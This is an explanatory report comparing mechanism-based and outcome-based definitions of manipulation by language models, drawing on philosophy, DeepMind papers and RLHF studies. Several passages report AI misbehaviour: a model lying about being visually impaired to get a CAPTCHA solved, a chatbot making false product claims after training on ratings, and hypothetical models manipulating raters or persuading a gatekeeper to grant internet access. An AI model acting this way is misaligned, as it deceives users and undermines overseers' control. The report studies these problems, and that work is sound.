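# Mechanism-based and outcome-based definitions of manipulation by language models

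## Two ways to define manipulation

In ordinary speech, manipulation means steering what someone thinks or does by underhand means, such as a guilt trip, a play on fear or a false deadline. Philosophers were analysing manipulation between people by the late 1970s, and legal scholars later wrote about its commercial forms. Interest has since extended to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people now ask them for advice about money, health and politics, and because developers want to know before releasing a model whether it manipulates its users. Finding out requires a definition, and none is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several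 rival accounts and notes that some philosophers doubt any definition can cover every case.

A mechanism-based definition counts influence as manipulation because of how it works, regardless of its result, while an outcome-based definition counts it as manipulation because of its result. Much of the disagreement over how to label or measure manipulation comes from this difference. The same conversation can be manipulation under one definition and not under the other.

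### The vocabulary

Influence is the broadest term and covers anything that shapes what another person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion confronts a person with an incentive too strong to resist, such as an imminent threat of violence. The victim may still be reasoning perfectly well. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the coercer leaves only one acceptable option and the victim rationally takes it. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person could in principle resist.

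In this report, "persuasion" covers both honest argument and manipulation, though some writers reserve the word for honest argument. Rational persuasion is persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, as a first approximation, is persuasion that bypasses or wears down a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias in judgement or misrepresenting the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, and manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people form judgements.

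Most of this literature treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. But people can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. A single conversation can also mix manipulation with rational persuasion. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites good evidence about the health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

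The last pair of terms concerns harm. Process harm is harm done by the way someone influences a person, usually to that person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm results from what the influenced person comes to believe or do. Rational persuasion can lead to outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who takes sensible advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the 2024 paper, holds that manipulation always does process harm, but does outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

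### Definitions by technique, by result, and by both

Current work on language models often defines manipulation by technique, a way of influencing someone that an observer can describe from what the model said. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in multi-turn conversations, sorts 15 strategies into three groups by how they act on the user: those that distort or withhold information, those that work on emotions, and those that hide the model's real aim, for example by appearing to concede. Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation by its process, but they measure results as well.

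An outcome-based definition must specify which outcome counts as manipulation. One option is a change in a person's beliefs or actions. Carroll and colleagues discuss earlier research that equated manipulation by recommender systems, the software that chooses posts or videos for a feed, with any significant change in a user's preferences. They reasonably consider this too broad. People change without anyone manipulating them, and a news feed that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs for the better. Similarly, a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more has to change what they believe to be useful.

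The other answer is harm to the person's interests. This seems rare as a complete definition of manipulation, probably because it would include all honest advice that turned out badly, but it is common as a basis for policy. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that AI companies' usage rules generally target harmful results, such as content that may encourage self-harm, regardless of the process that produces them.

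A mixed definition requires both a certain kind of technique and a certain kind of result. For example, under the philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically or likely not in that person's self-interest. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires both. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

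Writers can easily switch from one type of definition to another without noticing. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the 2026 study, describes harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". The study's own definition does not require a harmful choice. King was summarizing for general readers and presumably not proposing a different definition, but a rater who followed King's wording would label some conversations differently from a rater who followed the study's.

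### The savings conversation

An invented example shows which conversations those are. A user with savings in an ordinary account asks a chatbot what to do with them, and the chatbot urges the user to move the money into a risky fund. The user would otherwise have left the savings alone, so the chatbot's advice causes any move. Gains and losses are relative to leaving the money in the account.

In version A, the chatbot gives accurate reasons and states the risk. The user moves the money and loses. In versions B, C and D, the chatbot invents a deadline, claiming that the fund closes to new investors at midnight. The user in version B ignores the deadline and leaves the money where it is. The user in version C moves the money and gains, and the user in version D moves the money and loses.

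| Version | What the chatbot does | What the user does | Result for the user | Technique | Changed action | Harm | Technique plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives accurate reasons | Moves the money | Loses | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Invents a deadline | Ignores it | No change | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | Invents a deadline | Moves the money | Gains | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | Invents a deadline | Moves the money | Loses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

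*The last four columns show whether a definition that requires that condition counts the version as manipulation.*

Everyone agrees about version D. Version A is a problem for both outcome-based definitions because they count it as manipulation, even though the user had true reasons, knew the risk and took it. Someone could think the advice was poor, or that a chatbot should not push anyone's savings towards a risky fund, without thinking that the chatbot manipulated the user.

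Version B raises the question of whether a failed attempt counts. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation attempts can harm people regardless of their impact, and the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as an "attempt" to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short. One objection is that this user reasoned well, so it is hard to say what the process damaged. The objection has some force against calling the attempt harmful, but less against calling it manipulation if the label is meant to describe the chatbot's conduct, since a chatbot that invents deadlines will eventually meet a user who believes one. Anyone who wants to count only successful manipulation can require both a technique and a changed action, which leaves versions C and D.

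In version C the invented deadline works and the user ends up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and that most people still think such manipulation can be wrong to some degree. The chatbot's words and the user's actions may also be the same in versions C and D, with only the market's later movement differing. A definition that requires actual harm would then count the chatbot's conduct as manipulation in version D but not in version C.

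Defining the condition as likely harm, as Barnhill and the AI Act both do, makes the result depend less on luck. Version C might then count as manipulation if the fund was a bad bet for this user on the day of the conversation. But someone has to estimate the odds of harm for a particular person, which is harder than looking up a balance.

### What each party can see

A rater, the person who reads and labels conversations, can see the sentence about midnight in the transcript and give it the same label in versions B, C and D. But the rater needs outside knowledge to tell that the deadline is false, because real funds do sometimes close to new investors. That knowledge can come from the fund's actual terms, or from a test in which the developer has fixed the facts beforehand. The rater usually cannot see whether the user moved the money, because most people do that after the chat ends. A rater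 who must apply a harm-based definition using only the transcript therefore has to predict whether the user will be harmed.

An experimenter can also measure how much talking with a model changes people's decisions. In one task similar to the savings conversation, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to divide a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a high-risk one, aiming for the most profit over five years. Some participants then talked to a model that argued for one of the funds, while a comparison group read static cards that favored the same fund, and everyone divided the money again. Participants could also stake a small bonus on their final plan, so the researchers could measure an action as well as an opinion. People revise their plans for many reasons, including a second look at the question, so the researchers compared the two groups to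 see how much of the change came from talking with the model.

That gap is a difference between groups, so it cannot show that a given participant would have kept to the first plan without the model. It also does not separate users who responded to good reasons from users who responded to pressure, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". In the example, the measure would count version A along with versions C and D. It also does not measure harm directly, because the funds were fictitious and the researchers could not ethically have caused participants real losses. They used changed beliefs and actions as a stand-in for outcome harm.

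Judging whether a person was harmed requires learning more about them later. In the savings conversation, we would need to know how the fund performed, when the user needed the money, how much loss they could bear and what they would have done otherwise. The answer also depends on when we check, since a user who is down after one year may be up after five, which would turn version D into version C. El-Sayed and colleagues illustrate how harm depends on the person with calorie counting, which can bring one person to a healthy weight and push someone who is already underweight further down. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise can also require value judgements. Financial loss is about as simple a case as there is, but Carroll and colleagues argue that, outside simple settings, deciding which changes in a person are harmful involves value judgements that are contested.

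### Why this matters for training and testing

Developers also use human judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues warn that this gives models an incentive to win the raters' approval by any means available, including manipulation. If the raters cannot see the result of a conversation, training cannot reward a good result directly.

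In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of ratings affects a shopping chatbot that knows the features of three products when the customer does not. They trained one version of the model on ratings given at the end of the chat and another on ratings given after a simulated result of the purchase. A larger language model gave both sets of ratings in place of human raters. In a study that followed with 200 people, customers of the first model rated it 3.74 out of 5 straight after the chat, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirements. Their regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 64%. For the second model, the two scores were 3.69 and 3.71, and the regret rate was 23%.

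The two end-of-chat scores, 3.74 and 3.69, are almost the same. Someone with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second model and might have released the first. The study was small, used ready-made chatbot answers and imaginary purchases, and asked people how satisfied they were, not whether the chatbot had manipulated them. Still, a typical fault of training on immediate ratings was a false claim, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. A rater with the product table could have caught that from the transcript, without waiting to find out whether the user regretted the purchase.

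The definition also determines what a model would learn from training labels. Labels based on technique would penalise the invented deadline in versions B, C and D equally, and would not penalise the accurate but costly advice in version A. Labels based on changed action would penalise version A too, which would discourage the model from giving people good reasons. Labels based on actual harm would penalise the same invented deadline if the market fell but not if it rose.

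Testing before release can't draw on what is later learned about real users. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason to look at process as well as outcome, because a tester can reliably record what a model says before it is released. They add that if the techniques a model uses turned out to predict its effects on people, counting those techniques could provide an early warning.

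## Choosing the conditions a definition requires

It is easy to object to an invented deadline because it is false, but harder to object to guilt, flattery or fear, which a friend may use in ways that nobody would call manipulation. A definition needs a condition that separates manipulative uses from acceptable ones. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several: that the influence bypasses or damages reasoning, that it is hidden, that it harms the person, that it exploits a weakness, that the manipulator intends it, or that the manipulator has something to gain. Each fits some clear cases of manipulation but not others, and they require very different evidence.

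### Bypassing reason or making it worse

Hardly anything that people ordinarily call manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, though the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion can suggest otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates bypassing with the popular idea of subliminal advertising, where an unnoticed message to drink Coke makes someone go and buy one. In contrast, someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, and a user who hurries to beat an invented deadline may even be reasoning well from a false premise.

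Loosening the condition to cover any influence that isn't rational makes it too broad. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argued in 2012 that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even though they can sway people without telling them anything new. The same goes for dressing up for a job interview, which gives little evidence of what someone is usually like. We could count some appeals to emotion as part of reasoning, but we would then have to decide which ones, which is close to the original question.

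Other accounts focus on whether the influence makes someone's reasoning worse. The best known is Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account, in which a manipulator tries to induce a faulty state of mind, which can be a false belief, attention to something of little relevance, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. On this account, a fear appeal is acceptable when the danger warrants the fear. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account and says it covers many standard cases, but he argues that it ultimately fails.

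In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft with nearly the same definition as her 2014 work, Barnhill tests the idea on pairs of similar cases. In one case, a father objects to the cost of his daughter's trip to Brazil, but repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In the paired case, the daughter has embezzled money, and her father makes her feel guilty until she returns it. Barnhill counts only the first case as manipulation, because the guilt is excessive there and appropriate in the second. Similarly, she thinks it is manipulative to bake cookies so that a house smells good to buyers, but not to put fresh cookies in a bakery window.

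These pairs make labeling techniques difficult. Both fathers use "appeals to guilt", so a rater has to judge whether the guilt is warranted, and raters with different moral views may disagree.

The trickery account also leaves out manipulation that works through pressure. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not create any false belief or unsuitable emotion, because they work by making refusal unpleasant. In a 1986 example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient agrees out of intimidation without being convinced. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia article, suggested in 2025 that both work by inducing mistakes, and that the mistake people make under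 pressure is to act against their own better judgement. That may be true of the patient, but giving way to keep a doctor's goodwill could also be a sensible trade.

A rater who knows the facts can check for false claims and judge whether an emotion is out of proportion. Showing that a conversation damaged someone's reasoning requires further evidence. A researcher could ask people why they made a decision, correct any false claims, and see whether they would still make the same decision.

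### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. By "covertly" they mean that people are not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Their main concern is autonomy. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern, that people cannot consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it.

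People often notice manipulation, which is a problem for definitions that require it to be hidden. The daughter in Barnhill's example may see exactly what her father is doing and feel guilty anyway. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator must hide only their intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulates without hiding anything.

Carroll and colleagues still consider covertness a likely prerequisite. They argue that someone who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. This doesn't seem right for the daughter, because going to Brazil was still an acceptable option.

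Covertness may work better as a warning sign than as a required condition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, say the most influential view in the field is that manipulation is hidden influence, but they recommend treating covertness as a proxy that fails in cases such as guilt trips. Covertness also resembles what Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call an aggravating factor, which can make manipulation more effective or its effects worse.

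A measure of covertness must specify what is hidden. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques that covers cases where a person is unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decision. For example, a customer may know that a shop's chatbot is meant to sell televisions without noticing that it showed the most expensive one first to make the next one look cheap.

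The simplest test of covertness is to ask people what they noticed. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can be wrong about this, and that the question itself can prompt them to report influence. They suggest instead measuring how poorly people understand the system. This measure seems too broad for chatbots, because few users could explain how a language model works, so even a plain explanation of the tax rules would count as covert.

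### Self-interest and weakness

Barnhill's draft shows why a condition about harm is hard to state. She starts from Noggle's idea that manipulating someone means making them fall short of ideals, and finds it too broad. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush approves an invasion for that reason. His motives are far from ideal, but the adviser seems only to have given him political advice.

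Barnhill rejects an obvious repair, which is to require that the target ends up acting against their own interests. The counterexample is another case, in which a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Barnhill thinks the nurse manipulated him even though the medicine is good for him.

Barnhill's solution is to require that the way someone falls short is typically or likely not in their self-interest, whatever the result. Letting a flirtation settle a medical question is presumably a bad habit even if it works out once. Similarly, the user in the savings conversation gained, but they rushed the decision, which usually turns out badly. Barnhill might not count that conversation as manipulation, however, because she excludes plain lying, while Noggle includes it.

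Applying Barnhill's condition requires both evidence about how a certain kind of lapse usually affects people and some knowledge of the person's circumstances.

Barnhill then restates her definition in terms of weakness, which she thinks is closer to how people ordinarily understand manipulation. Under this version, a manipulator gets someone to give in to a trait that tends to lead them into mistakes, such as vanity or gullibility. But many manipulators exploit traits that are normally useful. In one example, a member of Congress overwhelms her listeners with acronyms and unfamiliar programmes, then shows them a single alarming chart. She is exploiting their sensible habit of looking for a simple pattern when they have too much information.

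Barnhill calls this a contextual weakness. The idea covers the example, but it makes the condition less restrictive because almost any trait can be a weakness in some context. A transcript can be good evidence of exploitation when a user mentions being lonely and the model then uses that loneliness to keep the user talking. Without such a disclosure, a researcher would need to know more about the user or compare how people with and without the trait respond.

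### Intent, carelessness and incentive

Requiring intent keeps accidents out of the definition, but it also excludes cases where people manipulate others without meaning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan isn't consciously trying to do that. Marcia Baron therefore proposes a weaker condition, that a manipulator wants the other person to do something and is reckless about how to bring it about.

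Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his view, a manipulator disregards whether the chosen method shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This condition is easier to apply to software than a requirement of intent. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps those that sell more. Without intending anything, the algorithm could settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

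A likely difficulty is that an equally careless system might settle on honest explanations only because they sold best, and it would be odd to call them manipulation. We could instead ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulative designs. We would then look for evidence in the company's records of what it knew and tested.

A definition can also depend on intent in a less obvious way. Noggle's 1996 account and Barnhill's draft use the manipulator's own standards to judge the target's beliefs and emotions, so a salesman who sincerely believed in the midnight deadline would not be manipulating anyone. Other philosophers use objective standards. The difference is large for a language model, because applying an objective standard requires only the fund's terms, while applying the manipulator's standard requires some way to tell what the model treats as true.

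Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training, or reduces its loss, the measure of error that training is designed to lower. A system may fail to act on an incentive, for instance because it was trained too little. It may also manipulate people without any incentive to influence them. For example, a model trained to predict the next word in novels and web pages can learn to guilt-trip people from those texts, even though no reader's reaction affected its loss.

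### A definition written for language models

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, a paper from DeepMind, combined several of these conditions. They reviewed the accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, found problems with each, and joined them with "or". Under their definition, a model manipulates a person if the person registers something from the model and responds in a way that benefits it, as a result of at least one of the following:

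- the model's message bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the model for not doing what it said.

Carroll and colleagues call the last of these "repercussions" and describe all three as notions of harm. All three are closer to process harm than to outcome harm, because Kenton and colleagues deliberately include cases that leave the person better off. Since the definition requires a response, it excludes the case in the savings conversation where the user ignored the deadline.

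The definition does not require intent, which would be difficult to establish in an AI system. It does require a benefit to the model, which, like an intent requirement, helps separate systematic manipulation from error. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring benefit by the model's training objective, or by whatever goal it turns out to pursue in situations unlike its training. A chatbot in use often receives no reward for a conversation, so in practice benefit may mean what training would have rewarded.

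The benefit condition fits the two dangers that most worry its proponents: a model that manipulates people into giving it better feedback, which is itself the reward, and a model that talks a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, such as access to the internet. It fits imitation poorly. If a model repeats a guilt trip from its training data and a user gives in, this may not benefit the model, and the guilt trip would then count as an error rather than manipulation. The distinction helps in finding the cause, although the effect on the user is the same.

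Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It could include anti-smoking images, sad stories, plot twists and jokes that depend on a brief false belief. They suggest that some entertainment might be excluded if the model makes clear that it is entertainment. From a safety perspective, they would rather know about such cases even if the influence is beneficial. A broad definition is reasonable for a monitoring system that picks out conversations for closer inspection, but it would be a poor basis for training because a model could learn to avoid telling moving stories.

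### Four axes and how to measure them

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They review ways of measuring each but do not settle on one definition.

For incentives, their main tool is the causal influence diagram. It shows a system's decisions, the parts of the world that those decisions affect, and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control something if a path from its decisions to its reward passes through that thing. Suppose that a recommender chooses a post at time *t*. The post changes the user's state, and that state affects the reward at time *t* + 1:

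post at *t* → user's state at *t* + 1 → reward at *t* + 1

If training maximises the total reward over time, the system has an incentive to change the user in ways that make later rewards easier to obtain. Training that considers only the immediate reward does not create this particular incentive.

Drawing the right diagram is difficult because it requires deciding which parts of a person to separate, such as beliefs and preferences. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied the method to language models. The diagram also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. When people rate a chatbot at the end of a chat, flattery and a clear, truthful answer follow the same path in the diagram, from the answer through the user's opinion to the rating.

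One way to measure intent is to look for signs that a system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Under one definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and stood to benefit. Checking foresight requires knowing how the system models the world, and this information is not readily accessible in a language model.

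A tester can also change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. For example, the tester could run the savings conversation many times with simulated users, some of whom respond to urgency and others only to evidence. If the model kept using deadlines with users who responded to them and switched to evidence with the others, that would suggest it was choosing words for their effect. This would not by itself show manipulation, since good teachers also adapt to their students.

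Some researchers leave harm out of their definitions because judging it involves disputed values. Franklin and colleagues quote a definition they credit to Carroll and colleagues, under which a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as though", a tester can rely on behaviour but still has to identify the incentive.

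During training, a system may try actions almost at random to see what earns a reward. If one of them happens to be covert, harmful and rewarding, it would count as manipulation under a definition that does not require intent. Carroll and colleagues consider such a definition somewhat too lax because the system does not take the action consistently.

### Five hard cases

The table applies some of these conditions to five cases from the literature, assuming that each attempt works.

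| Case | Influences by means other than reasons | Makes reasoning worse | Hidden from the person | Changed belief or action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic smoking warning | Yes | Not if the fear fits the risk | No | Yes | No |
| True but selective facts about plane crashes | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes | Depends on the trip |
| Opt-out organ donation | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
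| Maths tutor | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| User who asks to be pushed | Depends on the technique | Depends on the technique | No | Yes | Usually not |

A definition based only on changed beliefs or actions counts all five cases as manipulation, so it cannot distinguish the tutor from the person telling stories about crashes. A definition based on harm works well for the tutor and the smoking warning. It works less well for the crash stories, because the verdict depends on whether the traveller missed a wedding or an expensive holiday they would have regretted.

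The crash stories also show why checking facts isn't enough. Every statement is true, but the speaker gives rare events too much attention. A rater can recognise this from the transcript only if they know roughly how safe flying is and notice that the speaker never mentioned it. In the smoking case, the fear is proportionate if the picture shows a common result of smoking. A picture of a very rare disease, presented as typical, would be closer to the crash stories.

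Under opt-out organ donation, the authorities register people as donors unless they object. Carroll and colleagues use such defaults as an example of possibly beneficial manipulation, though they reverse the terms "opt-in" and "opt-out". The default raises registrations because opting out takes effort, and it gives no one a reason to donate.

Defenders of such nudges say that a form has to have some default. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another but are still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The comparison shows that an unavoidable influence can still be wrong if someone exploits it, but not that donation defaults are wrong. A list of verbal techniques could also miss influence through defaults, for example if a chatbot filled in a form for a user and ticked an optional box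 without comment.

The maths tutor has an incentive and, in the planning sense, an intent to change what students believe. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, which would include the tutor. To exclude the tutor, a definition has to combine incentive and intent with a condition about how the influence works. A tutor that shamed students into practising would then still count as manipulative, even if their marks improved.

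A user might consent to pressure, for example by asking a chatbot to nag them until they finish their coursework. Kenton and colleagues' definition could count this nagging as manipulation if the model benefited, although the user knows about it and wants it. Treating the request as consent to the nagging seems right, but the request would not cover an invented message from the university threatening expulsion unless the user had asked for that too. Raters also need to see the request, which may be in an earlier chat or in the chatbot's settings.

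### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose two models tell a user that a fund closes at midnight when it does not. One learned to do this in training that rewarded it for closing sales. The other learned the phrase from old advertisements and was never rewarded for users' decisions. A rater who reads both conversations sees the same words and cannot tell which model had an incentive to influence the user.

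Establishing the incentive requires knowing the reward, the training data and the period over which training counted rewards. Establishing intent requires repeated tests under different conditions, or evidence from inside the model. If a definition depends on what the model treats as true, it requires evidence that the model treated the deadline as false, and a single false sentence is not enough. Covertness depends mainly on what the user noticed, so even complete knowledge of the model would not be enough to establish it.

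These limits are a good reason to leave incentive and intent out of a label that raters apply to conversations, but not to ignore them altogether. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that models learn, and argue that changing those incentives could prevent it, whether or not the definition mentions them.

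## DeepMind's 2024 list of persuasive mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output without requiring intent, covertness or an incentive, which makes their definition easier to apply to a language model. They do quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, which requires both intent and covertness. Susser is one of the paper's 20 authors, along with Franklin, Kenton and Everitt, who had also worked on earlier definitions.

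### The three-part definition

Under the 2024 definition, a model's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does this in a way that is "likely to subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

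Heuristics are mental shortcuts, such as trusting a familiar name, and cognitive biases are the predictable errors these shortcuts can cause. Rational persuasion meets the first condition but not the other two.

All three conditions describe the output, so an invented deadline can count as manipulation even if the user ignores it. Unintentional errors can count too. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave a lawyer fictitious legal cases as manipulating the lawyer into believing the cases were real. Most people would probably call that an error. Akbulut and colleagues later described manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. Taken literally, that wording excludes such errors, but it brings back the problem of establishing intent in a model.

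In the paper's table of harms, rational persuasion and manipulation can both lead to outcome harm, but only manipulation does process harm. According to a note to the table, reasons count as rational persuasion only if the audience can follow them. Arguing in a language the person doesn't speak, or in unintelligible technical terms, is closer to manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A technical paragraph about pension rules could therefore be rational persuasion for an accountant but manipulation for a client who can't follow it.

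An appendix describes eight kinds of harm that persuasion can cause, including economic, physical and political harm. Another is harm to autonomy, for example when a user relies on a model for major life choices and gradually loses the habit of thinking them through. This overlaps with process harm, which is also mainly harm to autonomy. The two seem to differ in timing, since process harm happens during the conversation and the loss of habit develops later.

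### The six mechanisms and their ranking

El-Sayed and colleagues compiled their list by reviewing research in fields such as psychology, behavioural science and human-robot interaction, and by holding workshops with academics. They kept the mechanisms that had clear links to persuasion in existing research. The list, which they call a starting point, has six mechanisms and 37 model features that contribute to them.

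| Mechanism | Examples of contributing features | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, fearmongering, social conformity pressure | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", using a human name, simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, sycophancy | Intermediate |
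| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or personality | Lower |

Deception ranks high because El-Sayed and colleagues hold that it always circumvents rational decision-making. They illustrate misrepresented identity with a case OpenAI reported in 2023, in which a model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by claiming to be a human with a visual impairment. False expertise includes confidently stating nonsense.

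Manipulative strategies also rank high. Gaslighting tries to destabilise someone's sense of reality. Social conformity pressure adapts peer pressure to models, which cannot belong to someone's peer group but can claim that their friends would disapprove. The group also includes promises of reward, which the paper treats as deceptive only if they are broken, so a rater may need to know what happened after the conversation to label a promise correctly.

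Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. A model encourages it by using "I" or seeming to have feelings. Simulated emotion doesn't always make a model more persuasive. According to research the paper cites, guilt makes people more likely to agree, but anger sometimes provokes counter-arguments. Five of the nine features in this group, such as gaze and touch, require a body or an avatar, although the paper otherwise focuses on text.

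Trust and rapport aid persuasion because people are more inclined to agree to a request from someone they like. El-Sayed and colleagues see some process harm even in building rapport, because they hold that AI systems have no emotions and cannot form bonds, so a show of warmth may deceive people. They also see some process harm in altering the choice environment, meaning how a model or its interface presents options. An example is anchoring, where people rely too heavily on the first figure or suggestion they see.

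Personalisation ranks lowest because adapting an argument to someone can improve it. The paper gives the example of offering someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work. But personalisation can also make other mechanisms more effective, for instance if a model uses fearmongering on an anxious user.

The ranking reflects how likely each mechanism is to cause process harm, not how severe the harm would be. El-Sayed and colleagues use it to decide which mitigations to develop first, say that it "is not an exact science", and invite others to contest it. Critics are likely to object that the groups are too mixed to rank. Trust and rapport includes both ordinary politeness and a model telling a user that it depends on them emotionally, which seems far more dangerous. Cherry-picking ranks as only an intermediate risk, yet a chatbot that leaves out a fund's main risk can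 mislead someone as badly as one that lies about it.

Flattery also fits its group poorly. The paper lists it with praise under trust and rapport, but defines flattery between humans as insincere praise. A model that calls a weak business plan brilliant misrepresents information, which meets the definition's second condition, even though the trust and rapport group ranks below deception. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly classes flattery as a social strategy, separate from deception. Its researchers revised their categories while coding sample transcripts, partly to improve agreement between coders. Under either scheme, someone who counted only deception could miss the praise for the business plan.

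Neither the main list nor Appendix C, which gives the sources and reasoning for each feature, includes false urgency or scarcity. A tester who used only the original list could therefore easily overlook the invented deadline from the savings conversation. The definition still covers the deadline as misrepresented information, and Akbulut and colleagues include false urgency or scarcity among the eight cues they say they drew from the 2024 paper.

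Omitting scarcity could matter in practice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), researchers used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in each sentence, using a different taxonomy that includes scarcity. Scarcity appeared in 15% of sentences in a hotel scenario but in almost none in a donation scenario. One author checked 210 of the labels and found 88% correct. The study's totals count scarcity as an ethical strategy. That makes sense if a hotel really has only two rooms left, but not if the model made that up.

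### The case for starting with process

El-Sayed and colleagues accept that company rules against harmful results work well in clear cases. They argue that such rules work less well when the same advice, such as counting calories, can help one user but harm another who is already underweight. A developer could not write a sensible rule for or against such advice without knowing something about the user.

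The example supports the claim that outcome harm depends on context, but a rule about process might not protect the underweight user. If the chatbot gave accurate reasons for counting calories and used no pressure, it would have done no process harm as the paper defines it. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore present work on process as a complement to existing rules about outcomes.

The DeepMind paper gives five reasons for focusing on process. Consensus and tractability are mainly arguments about which harms are easier to agree on and prevent. Double impact is an empirical prediction that manipulative processes tend to produce harmful results. "Nature of the interaction" combines an observation about chatbots with a prediction about their effects. Neglectedness is a factual claim about what technology companies were doing in 2024.

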